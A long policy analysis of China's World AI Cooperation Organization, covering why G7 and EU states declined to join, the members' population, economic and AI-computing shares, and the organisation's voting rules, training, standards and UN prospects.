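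But the American objection has limits. The United States endorsed the Delhi Declaration at the same summit, along with the rest of the G7, the EU and China, according to Brookings, a Washington think tank. In May, Beijing announced that China and the United States had agreed to start a government-level dialogue on AI, according to CGTN's *China and US agree to launch intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). The State Department was also discussing some common problems with allies, according to Nextgov's *US opposes global AI standards but sees value coordinating on ‘real-world harms’* (2026). So the administration will sign a joint text with China and talk to it one to one, but it opposes an international body that might set rules.

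The EU has almost the opposite view. At the UN's Global Dialogue in Geneva in July, Roberto Viola of the European Commission spoke for the EU and its member states. He called the meeting "a unique moment" that could lay the foundation for wider cooperation, according to *Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026), published by the EU's diplomatic service, the EEAS. In New Delhi, Kratsios had singled out the same Dialogue as a forum with "a general atmosphere of fear". According to Tanner and colleagues, Viola also warned against a race to the bottom, while the American speaker, a senior adviser in Kratsios's office, stressed adoption and economic growth.

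The EU and the United States also regulate AI differently at home. The EU's AI Act places legal duties on companies according to how risky their systems are, with fines of up to 7 per cent of worldwide turnover for the most serious breaches. In an executive order of June 2026, President Trump asked developers of the most advanced models to give the government early access voluntarily, and ruled out any licensing requirement. The gap has narrowed a little because the EU has postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems by 16 months.

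The EU and the United States share a preference for working with each other, which may explain why both stayed out better than their views on international rules do. Opposition to such rules would not explain the EU's absence, nor would a wish for stricter ones explain that of the United States. At the G7 summit in June, Commission president Ursula von der Leyen called for closer cooperation on AI between the two, which she said made up 70 per cent of the world market, according to ICT Business' *G7 Summit Brought US-EU AI Cooperation into Focus*.

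### A Chinese host

Distrust of China is the explanation that best fits both the United States and the EU. DW reports that both have restricted technology imports from China on security grounds. The Chinese commentary on the Parliament's visit complained about a draft EU recommendation to phase out "high-risk suppliers" of hardware and AI models in 18 critical sectors. The draft named no companies, but many observers thought it was aimed at the Chinese telecoms equipment makers Huawei and ZTE.

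A government that is removing Chinese equipment from its own networks would have trouble explaining why it had joined WAICO, which will probably help sell such equipment elsewhere by matching buyers with suppliers.

In CEIAS's *China’s World AI Cooperation Organization and the future of AI governance* (2026), Veronika Blablová, a research fellow at the Slovak think tank, describes WAICO as a container for AI projects that China already runs with individual countries. She doubts that its main purpose is to set rules. She thinks it could bring China more partners, steady support for its positions at the UN, and new openings for Chinese AI. If she is right, G7 and EU members would gain little from joining, because they would be helping a competitor win customers.

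Some Western specialists did not think WAICO was worth much attention. Participants in a discussion that Tanner and colleagues summarise called it "more of an optics exercise" than a source of clear commitments. They also said, wrongly, that few African countries had taken part, when 10 of the 29 July signatories were African. Their view of the commitments is sounder, because China had published no budget or work programme for it.

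Despite the distrust, the United States held a dialogue with Beijing and Europeans visited Shanghai. Distrust better explains why these governments would not join an organisation that China had designed and would host.

### Human rights and sovereignty

According to Developing Telecoms, the WAICO agreement allows open participation, with no conditions about values or systems of government. China can therefore welcome democracies, monarchies and one-party states on equal terms, and no member has to justify how it uses AI at home.

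The 15 points in the chair's statement from Shanghai cover the protection of personal information, the safety of AI agents, and human control over AI. They mention workers' rights, property rights in data and intellectual property, and the equal rights of countries, but not human rights. The Council of Europe's convention, by contrast, has human rights, democracy and the rule of law in its title.

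Michael Caster, head of the China programme at the free-expression group ARTICLE 19, considers this difference fundamental. He told CEIAS that China's idea of "cyber sovereignty" means accepting state control of information, and that WAICO could normalise this approach without replacing any existing forum. Its members would train together and agree on practices, then promote them in more influential organisations. He called Serbia's signature a "wake-up call" for Europe.

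This may well have influenced EU governments, which have built human rights into their own AI law. It is much less convincing as an explanation for the current US administration's decision. In New Delhi, Kratsios spoke at length about sovereignty and did not mention human rights.

Human rights commitments do not fully explain the European decision. Brazil, Senegal and Serbia had accepted the human rights conditions of the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence (GPAI) and evidently saw no contradiction in joining WAICO too. A European government that wanted something else WAICO offered could have signed and declared that its human rights obligations came first.

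### Sanctioned members

The EU has sanctions on several signatories, including Russia, Belarus, Myanmar, Iran and Sudan. Attending a ceremony alongside a Russian official during the war in Ukraine would have been embarrassing for a European minister.

Joining would also have posed practical problems for EU members, because EU sanctions ban the export of many advanced technologies to Russia, along with related technical assistance. Sharing computing power or engineers through a joint WAICO project could break these rules if a Russian institute took part.

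But sanctions do not stop states from belonging to the same organisation. Russia is one of the largest shareholders in China's Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank, and Germany, France, Italy and the United Kingdom all remained members after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022. The bank put its activities in Russia and Belarus on hold that March. The presence of sanctioned states probably made it easier for European governments to refuse WAICO, but they would have had reasons to refuse anyway.

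### The forums they already have

G7 and EU governments also needed a new organisation less than most WAICO members did, because they had already set up several ways of working together on AI.

| Forum | What it does | G7 and EU participation | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hiroshima AI Process | Voluntary principles and a code of conduct for AI developers, with public reporting | All G7 countries and the EU | Outside |
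| GPAI, at the OECD | Shared principles, expert work and policy advice | All G7 countries and the EU | Outside |
| Council of Europe AI convention | Legal duties for states that ratify it | Canada, Japan, the UK, the US and the EU have signed | Has not signed |
| UN Global Dialogue | Discussion among all UN members | All | Takes part |

Japan started the Hiroshima process in 2023, while it chaired the G7. Companies that take part answer the same questions about how they test their models and manage risks, and the OECD publishes the answers. Companies face no penalty for poor or missing answers.

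GPAI began as a Canadian and French project, started work in 2020, and merged its activities with the OECD's AI work in 2024. Canada and France therefore already had an intergovernmental AI body whose design and entry conditions they had helped choose.

The convention creates the strongest legal obligations. A state that ratifies it must keep its public authorities' use of AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and must give people a way to challenge decisions that seriously affect their rights. The state has more freedom in how it deals with private companies, and it can exempt national security activities entirely. The United States signed in September 2024 under President Biden, but the Trump administration seems unlikely to ask the Senate to approve it.

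Most developing countries are outside these forums, apart from the UN Dialogue, and none of the forums offers training on the scale that poorer governments want. This helps explain why WAICO found members so quickly in Africa and Asia. Germany and Japan can train their own officials and buy their own computers, so these gaps hardly matter to them.

Belonging to another forum is not a reason to refuse a new one. Governments often join several organisations that do similar work. In 2015, for example, European members of the World Bank and the Asian Development Bank also joined the China-led Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank.

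### Why Europe joined China's bank in 2015

The Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank is the best comparison, because China proposed it, based it in Beijing and invited everyone, and the United States disapproved. The United Kingdom announced on 12 March 2015 that it would apply to become a founding member. An American official complained to the Financial Times about a trend of "constant accommodation" of China. Germany, France and Italy also announced applications within a week. The bank began with 57 founding members, including 14 of the 28 countries then in the EU. Canada joined later, but Japan and the United States have not joined.

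When European governments joined the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank, they knew how much they would contribute and how much influence they would get. The bank was to have $100 billion in capital. Germany subscribed about $4.5 billion, France $3.4 billion, the United Kingdom $3.1 billion and Italy $2.6 billion, although they had to pay in only a fifth of that. Together they received about an eighth of the votes, and China could not take the most important decisions alone. WAICO's voting rules and budget are not public, so a finance ministry could not weigh the cost of joining against the influence it would gain.

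The bank also offered commercial benefits. Its charter lets companies from any country compete for the contracts it finances, which appealed to European engineering firms and banks. George Osborne, then the British finance minister, wanted London to become the main Western centre for trading China's currency. WAICO's plans for matching buyers with suppliers might also benefit a European company such as Mistral, the French AI developer, but Chinese companies will probably get most of the business.

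The Europeans applied to the bank early enough to influence its rules. Founding members were still negotiating the charter in the spring of 2015 and signed it only at the end of June. The White House said it hoped the United Kingdom would use its voice to push for high standards. By contrast, China's reported invitation to the Commission came three months after the WAICO agreement was signed, when the text was fixed. European governments might have had more influence during the preparatory work in 2025, but it is unclear how much of the drafting China was willing to share.

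Relations with China have changed even more. In 2015 the British government promised a "golden decade" in relations with Beijing. By 2019 the European Commission called China a "systemic rival", as well as a partner and competitor. The following year the United Kingdom ordered its telecoms companies to remove Huawei equipment from their 5G networks. Italy joined the Belt and Road Initiative, China's global infrastructure programme, in 2019 and left in 2023. China's support for Russia during the war in Ukraine damaged relations further. All this made any new Chinese organisation harder to join, though none of it was about AI. The mediation body that China founded in Hong Kong in 2025 attracted no G7 or EU signatories either.

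The United States also has more leverage over AI than it had over development loans. In 2015 it could object when a country bought shares in a bank, but it had little to withhold in response, whereas its allies in 2026 depend on American chips and models. Tanner and colleagues report that many Pax Silica partners wanted assurances about access to advanced American models after the US government held up the release of Anthropic's Fable 5. El-Taher (2026) notes that countries using American technology could also face US export controls on advanced chips. No one is known to have threatened a European government over WAICO, but European governments would have seen the risk of losing access to this technology.

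Finally, no large Western country joined WAICO first. Britain's announcement in March 2015 that it would join the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank made it easier for Germany, France and Italy to follow, and Australia and South Korea applied before the end of that month. Even Hungary, which had courted Chinese investment for years, did not sign on to WAICO. If one large EU country had joined, others might have reconsidered, although EU members would still have had to settle how far EU law allowed them to act alone.

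Relations with China and dependence on American technology probably mattered most of these differences. Published voting rules and an earlier invitation would have made WAICO easier to consider, but they would not have removed either problem.

### Would joining give Europe influence?

There is a reasonable case for taking part, since WAICO will exist whether or not Europe approves, and members can argue about its standards and projects while they are being written. Beijing Review's *Why EU-China Must Team Up on AI Governance* (2026), an opinion article in a Chinese state magazine, treats cooperation between the EU and China as settled and discusses only where and how it would work best. The magazine has an obvious interest in that conclusion, but there are also independent arguments for it.

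Safety is the strongest argument for European involvement. Blablová notes that, in some studies, leading Chinese models were easier to push into breaking their own safety rules than comparable Western ones. She suggests that WAICO could make AI safer if it encouraged more rigorous testing. European governments have experience with this kind of testing, and many people in WAICO countries will use Chinese models whatever Europe does.

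The bank's record gives some support to the view that members can influence an institution from inside. The bank adopted environmental and social rules similar to those of older development banks, and it stopped its work in Russia and Belarus within days of the 2022 invasion of Ukraine. European members probably contributed to both decisions, but China also had its own reason to agree, because the bank needed to protect its credit rating.

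Canada had a worse experience, freezing its ties with the bank in June 2023 after Bob Pickard, the bank's Canadian communications chief, resigned and said Chinese Communist Party members dominated it. The bank denied this, and its internal review found no evidence for it. The dispute still shows how hard it can be for a minority shareholder to know who makes the decisions.

G7 and EU states would find it harder to win influence in WAICO. If all 31 of them joined the existing 38 members and each state had one vote, they would hold only 45 per cent of the votes. One or two European countries joining alone would have almost no influence unless they could persuade members such as Brazil and Indonesia to vote with them. China, however, could immediately cite a European member as proof that WAICO was a global organisation. Caster similarly saw Serbia as lending the organisation early legitimacy,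 but he warned that dismissing WAICO would have serious consequences.

Observing WAICO would require less commitment than joining, and would avoid some of the legal problems of the EU becoming a member. European officials could see which standards and suppliers WAICO was promoting without endorsing its decisions. But they would have no vote, and China and the other members could decide how much to show them.

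Europeans already have a better option for technical standards. China, the United States and many European countries work together on AI standards in a joint committee of the International Organization for Standardization and the International Electrotechnical Commission. European engineers can argue with Chinese ones there under published rules, and they have a vote.

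## How much of the world's people, wealth and AI capacity do the members have?

The 37 states known to have signed have about two-fifths of the world's people and a quarter of its economic output. Without China, they have under a quarter of the people, about 9 per cent of the output and probably only a few per cent of the AI computing power.

### People and output

| Group | Share of 193 UN members | Population | Output at market rates | Output at purchasing power | AI computing power |
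|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 29 July signatories | 15% | 2.99 billion (36%) | $28.8 trillion (24%) | $68 trillion (33%) | 15–25% |
| The 29 without China | 15% | 1.58 billion (19%) | $9.4 trillion (8%) | $27 trillion (13%) | Under 10% |
| 37 identified signatories | 19% | 3.32 billion (40%) | $29.8 trillion (25%) | $72 trillion (35%) | 15–25% |
| The 37 without China | 19% | 1.91 billion (23%) | $10.4 trillion (9%) | $31 trillion (15%) | Under 10% |

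The populations are UN estimates for mid-2025, and national output comes from the IMF's October 2025 estimates for that year. The IMF does not cover Cuba, so the market-rate column uses an older World Bank figure of about $107 billion, and the purchasing-power column leaves Cuba out. The percentages of world output at market rates are based on the World Bank's total of $118.4 trillion, from *Gross Domestic Product for World* in FRED, an American economic database. The ranges for computing power come from a separate survey, discussed below.

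The totals add up as follows.

| Members | Population (millions) | Market rates ($ trillion) | Purchasing power ($ trillion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | 1,416 | 19.40 | 41.0 |
| Indonesia | 286 | 1.44 | 5.0 |
| Pakistan | 255 | 0.41 | 1.7 |
| Brazil | 213 | 2.26 | 5.0 |
| Russia | 144 | 2.54 | 7.1 |
| Ethiopia | 136 | 0.11 | 0.5 |
| 23 other July 16 signatories | 545 | 2.60 | 7.3 |
| Eight later signatories | 330 | 1.03 | 4.3 |
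| **All 37** | **3,325** | **29.79** | **71.9** |

Market rates convert each country's output into dollars at the going exchange rate. Purchasing power adjusts for local prices, which makes poorer countries' economies look larger because a dollar buys more in Addis Ababa, for example, than in New York. The choice matters a great deal for some members, such as Ethiopia. The World Bank's *Gross domestic product 2023* (2024) put Ethiopia's output at $164 billion at market rates. Two years later it was about $110 billion, although the economy had grown, because Ethiopia had floated its currency in 2024, which then lost more than half its value. At purchasing power, Ethiopia's output rose from $347 billion in 2022, according to the World Bank's *Gross domestic product 2022, PPP* (2023), to nearly $500 billion in 2025.

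For AI, market exchange rates are usually the better measure, since the Ethiopian government, for example, pays for Nvidia chips in dollars. Purchasing power is more useful for estimating what it can spend on local engineers, teachers and buildings.

WAICO's members produce more than the G7 countries at purchasing power parity, but a little over half as much at market exchange rates. The G7 countries have about 10 per cent of the world's people, 44 per cent of its output at market rates and 28 per cent at purchasing power parity.

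### Do the members cover nearly half the world?

The 37 members have 40 per cent of the world's people. They cover about 57 million square kilometres, or 42 per cent of the world's land outside Antarctica, and Russia, China and Brazil account for three-fifths of that land. SESEC reports an estimate by the China Centre for International Science and Technology Exchange that the members have nearly half of the world's territory and population, but this is too high for both.

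The unnamed 38th member is very unlikely to make up the difference. Reaching even 47 per cent of the world's population would take another 540 million people, and India is the only country outside the organisation with that many. Without China, the members' share of the world's land falls only to 35 per cent, but their share of its people falls to 23 per cent.

### Where the computing power is

According to the *Preliminary Report* (2026) of the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on Artificial Intelligence, 75 per cent of the computing power of the 500 largest known AI clusters is in the United States, 15 per cent is in China and 10 per cent is in the rest of the world.

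The panel took these shares from *Trends in AI Supercomputers* by Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025), who searched company announcements, news reports and existing lists for machines that could train large AI models. Their dataset contains about 500 systems from 2019 to early 2025 and is not a ranking of the 500 largest machines of 2025. When each system started running, it had at least 1 per cent of the power of the world's leading system at the time. They measured power as the combined theoretical maximum speed of a system's chips, which is higher than the speed reached in practice.

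Pilz and colleagues estimate that the survey covers only 10 to 20 per cent of the world's AI supercomputing capacity, though they think the split between countries is broadly representative. The Federal Reserve (2026), using later data from the same project, warned that the figures for China should be treated as lower bounds because so little is public about its computing infrastructure.

The shares also reflect where machines are located, which is not always where their owners or users are. For example, a company in Jakarta can rent a machine in Virginia. Five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held about 71 per cent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, according to *Geopolitics of AI*, an overview by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware. Some of these companies' machines are outside the United States.

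On the panel's figures, WAICO's members have at least 15 per cent of the world's AI computing power, which is China's share, and at most 25 per cent. The true share must be lower than 25 per cent, because that figure would require every machine outside the United States and China to be in a member state. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* puts Europe's share at about 5 per cent, and Japan, South Korea, India and the Gulf states also have machines. The 36 members other than China may well have less than 5 per cent between them.

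Newer estimates give China a smaller share. In October 2026, Epoch AI used customs records to trace where AI chips had gone since 2022. It found that 72 per cent of the computing power had ended up in the United States and about 10 per cent in China, including chips China made itself. That leaves about 18 per cent for all other countries, so members such as Malaysia may have more than the older survey suggests.

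Smuggling makes all of these figures less certain. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought the equivalent of between 290,000 and 1.6 million Nvidia H100 chips into China by the end of 2025. Its middle estimate is 660,000, about a third of the country's total computing power. Some of the chips may have passed through Malaysia, another WAICO member. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China.

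### Horinger and Colossus 2

In November 2026 Epoch AI estimated that Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, had 7 per cent of the AI computing power of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

| | Horinger | Colossus 2 |
|---|---|---|
| AI computing power (H100-equivalents) | 81,000 | 1,475,000 |
| Power for computing equipment | 170 MW | 1,246 MW |
| H100-equivalents per megawatt | About 480 | About 1,180 |

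The figures for Horinger come from Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*, and those for Colossus 2 come from a later update of Epoch AI's list of data centres. An H100-equivalent is the computing power of one H100, a chip Nvidia introduced in 2022. On the updated figures, Horinger has only 5.5 per cent of the computing power of Colossus 2, probably because Colossus 2, the American site, kept growing. In early November, Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) still listed Colossus 2 at 946 megawatts.

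Horinger has less computing capacity than Colossus 2 because it has only about 14 per cent of the power supply and its Huawei chips do less than half as much computing per megawatt. Epoch AI expects Horinger to reach 141,000 H100-equivalents in early 2028, less than a tenth of what Colossus 2 has now.

A much larger site may replace Horinger as the best example of what China can build. Tom's Hardware's *Z.ai powers up 1GW AI data center built entirely on Chinese chips* describes the site, which the Chinese AI company Z.ai has started using. If it were full of chips as efficient as those at Horinger, it would have nearly 480,000 H100-equivalents, about a third as many as Colossus 2. But Tom's Hardware doubts there are enough chips to fill sites of this size. SMIC, the Chinese company that makes Huawei's AI chips, is running its most advanced stable production process at over 93 per cent of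 capacity, and the fast memory the chips need is scarce.

The chip shortage will probably last. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4 per cent as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps only 1 per cent by 2028 if it cannot buy foreign memory. The shortage is already affecting Chinese companies. Moonshot AI stopped taking new subscribers after it launched Kimi K3, to keep enough computing power for existing ones.

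### How far behind are Chinese models?

China produced about a third of the world's notable AI models in 2025 with about a tenth to a seventh of the computing power. According to the UN panel, American institutions produced 59 of these models, Chinese institutions 35, and those in all other countries 13.

The best open-weight models are mostly Chinese, so the gap between open-weight and closed models is a reasonable measure of how far what China offers other WAICO members trails the best American products. Epoch AI found that in the first months of 2026, the best open-weight models were on average four months behind the best closed ones on an index that combines many tests.

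*How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 tests, found a wider gap. Open models were four to six months behind on tests with public questions and eight to ten months behind on tests with private ones, possibly because models can learn the answers to public tests during training, which inflates their scores. The private tests are probably the better guide to how a model will handle a ministry's own documents, which it has never seen.

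Even a ten-month delay matters little for most of what WAICO's poorer members want to do. A model that can translate health advice or sort tax forms remains useful after a better one comes out. The delay matters more in cybersecurity, where an attacker may have the newer model.

*Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* (Goujon, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) rates China as level in AI models with a group it calls the G7+. It rates the G7+ as dominant in semiconductors, cloud services and digital applications, and slightly ahead in communications networks. It rates China as ahead in energy and dominant in critical raw materials and connected devices. Comparing computing power alone therefore understates what China could supply, since a country building a data centre also needs power equipment and a network.

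However, China's six leading AI companies together have about a tenth of the AI revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Epoch AI. That gives them less to spend on the next generation of models.

### What the other members have

Most of the other members have very little AI capacity. ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) cites University of Oxford research that found only 32 countries host the kind of data centres that advanced AI needs. WAICO has more than 32 members, and the 32 countries with these data centres include the United States and much of Europe.

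Five members besides China are large or rich enough, or have attracted enough investment, to be worth checking individually.

| Member | AI models | Chip industry | Computing power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russia | Sber's GigaChat, Yandex's YandexGPT | Mikron, which makes older types of chip | Supercomputers at Sber and Yandex |
| Brazil | Maritaca AI's Sabiá, for Portuguese | Small | Santos Dumont, a public research supercomputer; very large sites planned |
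| Malaysia | YTL's ILMU, for Malay | A world centre for assembly and testing | Large data centres in Johor |
| Indonesia | Sahabat-AI, based on American open models | Some assembly | Data centres around Jakarta and on Batam |
| Kazakhstan | Kazakh-language models based on Meta's | Very small | Two Nvidia supercomputers; a large site planned |

Russia is the most independent of the five in AI models, but sanctions prevent it from legally buying the best chips, and it cannot make them itself. The most advanced production lines at Mikron, a Russian chipmaker, use technology from the 2000s.

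Malaysia has the strongest position in hardware. It does about 13 per cent of the world's chip assembly and testing, the stages that turn a finished silicon wafer into working parts. Epoch AI also names two sites in Johor, across the strait from Singapore, among the main AI data centres outside the United States. Both belong to DayOne, a Singapore-based company that began as the international arm of the Chinese operator GDS. Malaysia collects taxes from these sites and has some power to regulate them, but that does not allow its government to use the chips.

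Most of the AI capacity in Brazil and Kazakhstan is planned but not yet built. The developer of Rio AI City, in Rio de Janeiro, has announced 1.5 gigawatts of capacity, more than Colossus 2 has today. If the planned data centre at Ekibastuz in Kazakhstan gets its 100,000 chips and they are at least as powerful as H100s, it will have more computing power than Horinger has now. The chips would probably be American, so the United States would have some control over whether they were delivered.

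There may be other large sites that are not widely known. Epoch AI's *Methodology* estimates that its database of data centres covers 46 per cent of the world's AI computing power, and most of the sites in it are American. It is much less likely that a member has an unknown factory for advanced AI chips. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost all of them, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*. China, through SMIC, is the only WAICO member that makes competitive AI chips.

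The smaller economies matter more as suppliers of raw materials. Indonesia mines over half of the world's nickel, Brazil has some of the largest known reserves of rare earths, and Myanmar supplies China with several of the scarcest ones. These resources, together with Kazakhstan's uranium, give the members some bargaining power but do not help them run AI services such as a health ministry's chatbot.

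### How much depends on China

| Measure | China's share of the 37 members' total |
|---|---|
| Number of states | 3% |
| Territory | 17% |
| Population | 43% |
| Output at purchasing power | 57% |
| Output at market rates | 65% |
| AI computing power (UN panel's figures) | At least 60% |
| Notable AI models in 2025 | At least 73% |

The last two figures are minimums for China's share, because they assume that every machine and model outside the United States and China belongs to a WAICO member. China's actual share of both is probably much higher, although Malaysia's data centres make its share of computing power hard to estimate precisely.

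Russia, Brazil and Indonesia produce 60 per cent of the members' output, excluding China's. The remaining 33 members have a combined economy of about $4.2 trillion, slightly smaller than Japan's.

Counting states gives Dominica, with about 66,000 people, the same weight as China, with 1.4 billion. That is a sensible way to measure diplomatic support, since each has one vote in the UN General Assembly. Population is a better measure of how many people might one day use the systems WAICO promotes, and how many languages those systems will have to handle. Neither measure shows which states can build them. The eight states that signed at the end of July added 330 million people to the membership, nearly as many as live in the United States, but their combined economy is about a thirtieth the size of the American one.

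## What can the organisation do without the West?

WAICO can run training and technology projects without any Western member, because China can pay for them and many governments want them. The West's absence matters more for technical standards and at the UN, where WAICO's members make up only about a fifth of member states. It matters most for safety rules on the most advanced AI models, since American companies build most of those models. By early December 2026, WAICO had not visibly started any of this work.

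### What the agreement allows

The official summaries of the agreement left out how WAICO will vote and raise money. Magliveras, a professor of public international law at the University of the Aegean, fills in most of the gaps by going through the text article by article (2026).

The text limits all of WAICO's functions to civilian AI, so the organisation has no role in military uses such as autonomous weapons.

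The Council first tries to reach consensus. If that fails, it can decide by a two-thirds majority of the members present and voting, as long as two-thirds of all members attend. Magliveras counts votes by member, which implies that each state has one vote and that China has no veto.

| Members | Minimum attendance | Votes needed at minimum attendance | Votes needed if all attend |
|---|---|---|---|
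| 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 29 | 20 | 14 | 20 |
| 38 | 26 | 18 | 26 |

These figures assume that nobody abstains. Magliveras gives lower figures: 13 votes if there are 29 members and one vote if there are three. But 13 is just short of two-thirds of 20, and one vote would be enough only if the other member present abstained.

But he is right that a very small group could run WAICO at first. The agreement needs only three ratifications to enter into force, and China and Russia have already approved it. If one more state ratifies it, those three governments could adopt the rules of procedure and financial rules for everyone who joins later.

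Members will pay annual contributions on a scale based on the one used by the Universal Postal Union, the UN agency for international mail, which has a special class for the least developed countries. WAICO can also earn income from its projects and take money from other governments, companies and individuals. The Council must approve these outside contributions, and they must not distort WAICO's aims. An American foundation could pay for a WAICO course even though the United States is not a member. So could Huawei, though that would be awkward because WAICO helps governments find suppliers.

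A government thinking of joining can therefore work out how much its vote would count, but not yet how much it would have to pay.

### Training and technology projects

These projects need a donor and willing recipients, and WAICO has both. China was already running similar projects with some of the same countries. *China's Pivot on Global AI* (Basu, 2026) mentions a China-BRICS AI centre set up in Shanghai in January 2025 and a joint innovation centre with Laos. Basu expected China to use WAICO to expand this network.

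The BRICS centre also serves companies. In July 2025 it launched a committee of businesses, whose first product was a guide to the global expansion of AI companies, according to the Shanghai Municipal Government's *Key alliances launched to boost China-BRICS AI cooperation* (2025). WAICO's training could similarly help Chinese suppliers find customers.

Joseph Muliaro Wafula, who runs an AI centre at Jomo Kenyatta University in Kenya, expected existing links to speed up the work. His university and Fudan University in Shanghai both belong to a UN-supported network for AI capacity building, he said in CGTN's *Does AI Governance Need a “Circle of Friends”?* (2026). With these links, the two universities could also run courses together without WAICO.

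Without Western members, WAICO will have fewer donors and teachers, and its matching service covers supply and demand "among Member States". A health ministry that asks WAICO for a system to read X-rays may therefore see mostly Chinese offers, unless the Council opens the service to outsiders. That means less competition within WAICO, but the ministry can still buy from a German or American company on its own.

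A bigger risk is that Chinese companies stop giving their models away. Participants in the discussion that Tanner and colleagues summarise suggested that China had so far built capacity abroad more through open models than through diplomatic commitments. Alicia García Herrero, an economist at the investment bank Natixis, told CEIAS that this strategy has a commercial weakness. A company cannot charge much for a model that anyone can download, and fierce competition in China lowers profits further. If Chinese companies ran short of money and closed their models, poorer members would probably lose more than they do from the West's absence from WAICO.

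Training is the easiest of WAICO's possible functions to check. China has promised 5,000 places over five years, though it has not said that WAICO will manage them. Danil Kerimi, who sits on an oversight committee at the World Intellectual Property Organization, told CGTN that this was "a real number, one that will have to be met".

### Technical standards

A technical standard is an agreed specification, such as a format for exchanging data between AI systems or a test of how often a face-recognition system makes mistakes. WAICO's members can adopt Chinese standards at home without anyone else's consent. A government can copy a standard into its national rules, require it in public tenders, or buy equipment that already follows it.

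Basu argues that China has long relied on this last route. Its companies exported 5G networks and face-recognition systems through the Digital Silk Road, the technology part of the Belt and Road Initiative, and gained influence over the standards those systems use. Veronika Blablová of CEIAS expects AI norms to spread similarly, through models and infrastructure more than documents.

Digital television is a useful precedent. Cuba, Laos, Cambodia and Pakistan, all now WAICO members, chose China's broadcasting standard. But Brazil adapted the Japanese standard, which Venezuela and Nicaragua also chose. Most of Africa chose the European standard, and the Chinese company StarTimes built networks in Zambia and Mozambique that use it. Countries that use Chinese equipment therefore do not always adopt Chinese standards, especially where their region has already settled on another.

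The members could also act together in the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN agency that sets many technical standards for telecoms. Its standards are voluntary, but they influence policy in countries that write few of their own. The Financial Times reported in 2019 that Chinese companies, including ZTE and Dahua, were helping to write ITU standards for facial recognition, and that governments in Africa, the Middle East and Asia often adopted the agency's standards as policy.

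Thirty-eight states are about a fifth of the ITU's 194 members, too few to win a contested vote alone. ITU technical groups usually approve standards by consensus rather than by vote, and objections from one or two governments at a meeting can be enough to block a standard. Western governments are all in the ITU, so they can block a standard that WAICO's members have agreed among themselves, and WAICO's members can block Western proposals in the same way.

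ITU members have split along similar lines before. At a 2012 conference in Dubai, 89 states, including China and Russia, signed new telecoms regulations that the United States and most of Europe rejected, partly because they feared more government control of the internet. Kenya, now a WAICO member, did not sign either. In 2019 Huawei and its Chinese partners began promoting a new design for the internet's basic protocol at the ITU, but European and American opposition stopped it. In the 2022 election for ITU secretary-general, the American candidate beat a Russian by 139 votes to 25. The ballot was secret, but many of the states now in WAICO must have voted for the American.

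These cases suggest that a common position is possible but that WAICO membership will not automatically produce one. Standards for AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own, are a likely test, since participants in Tanner and colleagues' discussion thought China and the United States might split over them.

China can also work through the ITU directly. During the agency's AI summit in July 2026, a Chinese government research academy launched an initiative to pool tests and benchmarks for AI models from organisations around the world.

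Standards may have become a lower priority for WAICO since China proposed it. In July 2025 Ma Zhaoxu, the vice foreign minister, said WAICO would begin by drafting technical and ethical guidelines, according to Outlook Business' *What's 'World AI Cooperation Organization' Launched by China to Counter Western Dominance*. A year later, Chinese officials listed three priorities, which began with training and did not include standards. They may have concluded that free training would attract more members than new rules.

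### A common voice at the UN

Basu expects China to build agreement inside WAICO and then use it to coordinate positions at the UN. The absence of Western governments would make agreement easier, because members could settle on a text before bargaining with the governments most likely to object.

Thirty-eight votes are well short of a majority in the General Assembly, where 193 states can vote and a majority can take up to 97. China can also work through larger groups. With Zambia, it co-chairs a Group of Friends on AI capacity building, which according to Basu has 80 members, including UN entities. Most developing countries negotiate together in the Group of 77, which has more than 130 members and often issues joint statements with China.

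WAICO could add a permanent staff to draft positions, and it might gain observer status at the UN General Assembly. The Assembly can grant this status to intergovernmental organisations, as it did to the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank in 2018. Observers may speak but not vote.

But the members may struggle to agree on a position. Michael Caster of ARTICLE 19 told CEIAS that China prefers UN processes in which governments negotiate with one another over those that give companies and civil society a larger role, such as the Internet Governance Forum. Brazil has long defended that larger role, and in 2014 it hosted NETmundial, a large international meeting on internet governance where companies and civil society took part alongside governments. A joint WAICO position would probably have to be vague about their role or leave it out.

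The UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance has the opposite strengths and weaknesses. It includes every government whose consent a worldwide rule would need, but it cannot make binding rules and has only one more session scheduled. Some participants in Tanner and colleagues' discussion saw its first session as the first real opportunity for governments of the Global South to influence AI governance, while others found the session too abstract.

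Magliveras thinks WAICO could gain influence from this weakness. If it produced binding rules on AI first, he argues, the UN could hardly leave it out of later talks, and its work could become part of the basis for a UN legal text. This is possible, but members would have to bind themselves to rules, and other governments would have to accept a text they did not negotiate. He also imagines the UN's scientific panel drafting the text, which is unlikely. Its co-chairs made no policy recommendations in their first report because they thought doing so would politicise the evidence.

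The two bodies have no known formal arrangement for working together. Chinese officials said in July that WAICO would explore cooperation with the UN and other international organisations, according to 孙 and 周. Golestan Sally Radwan, chief digital officer of the UN Environment Programme, told CGTN that she hoped to be invited to take part and that WAICO was so far "mainly between countries". The Council could admit her agency as an observer.

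### What Guterres's attendance means

The UN secretary-general's presence at the signing gave WAICO prestige and suggested that he saw it as compatible with the UN's own work. He had good reason to encourage that compatibility. China is the second-largest contributor to the UN's regular budget, and he used his speech in Shanghai to ask for support for two UN projects on AI.

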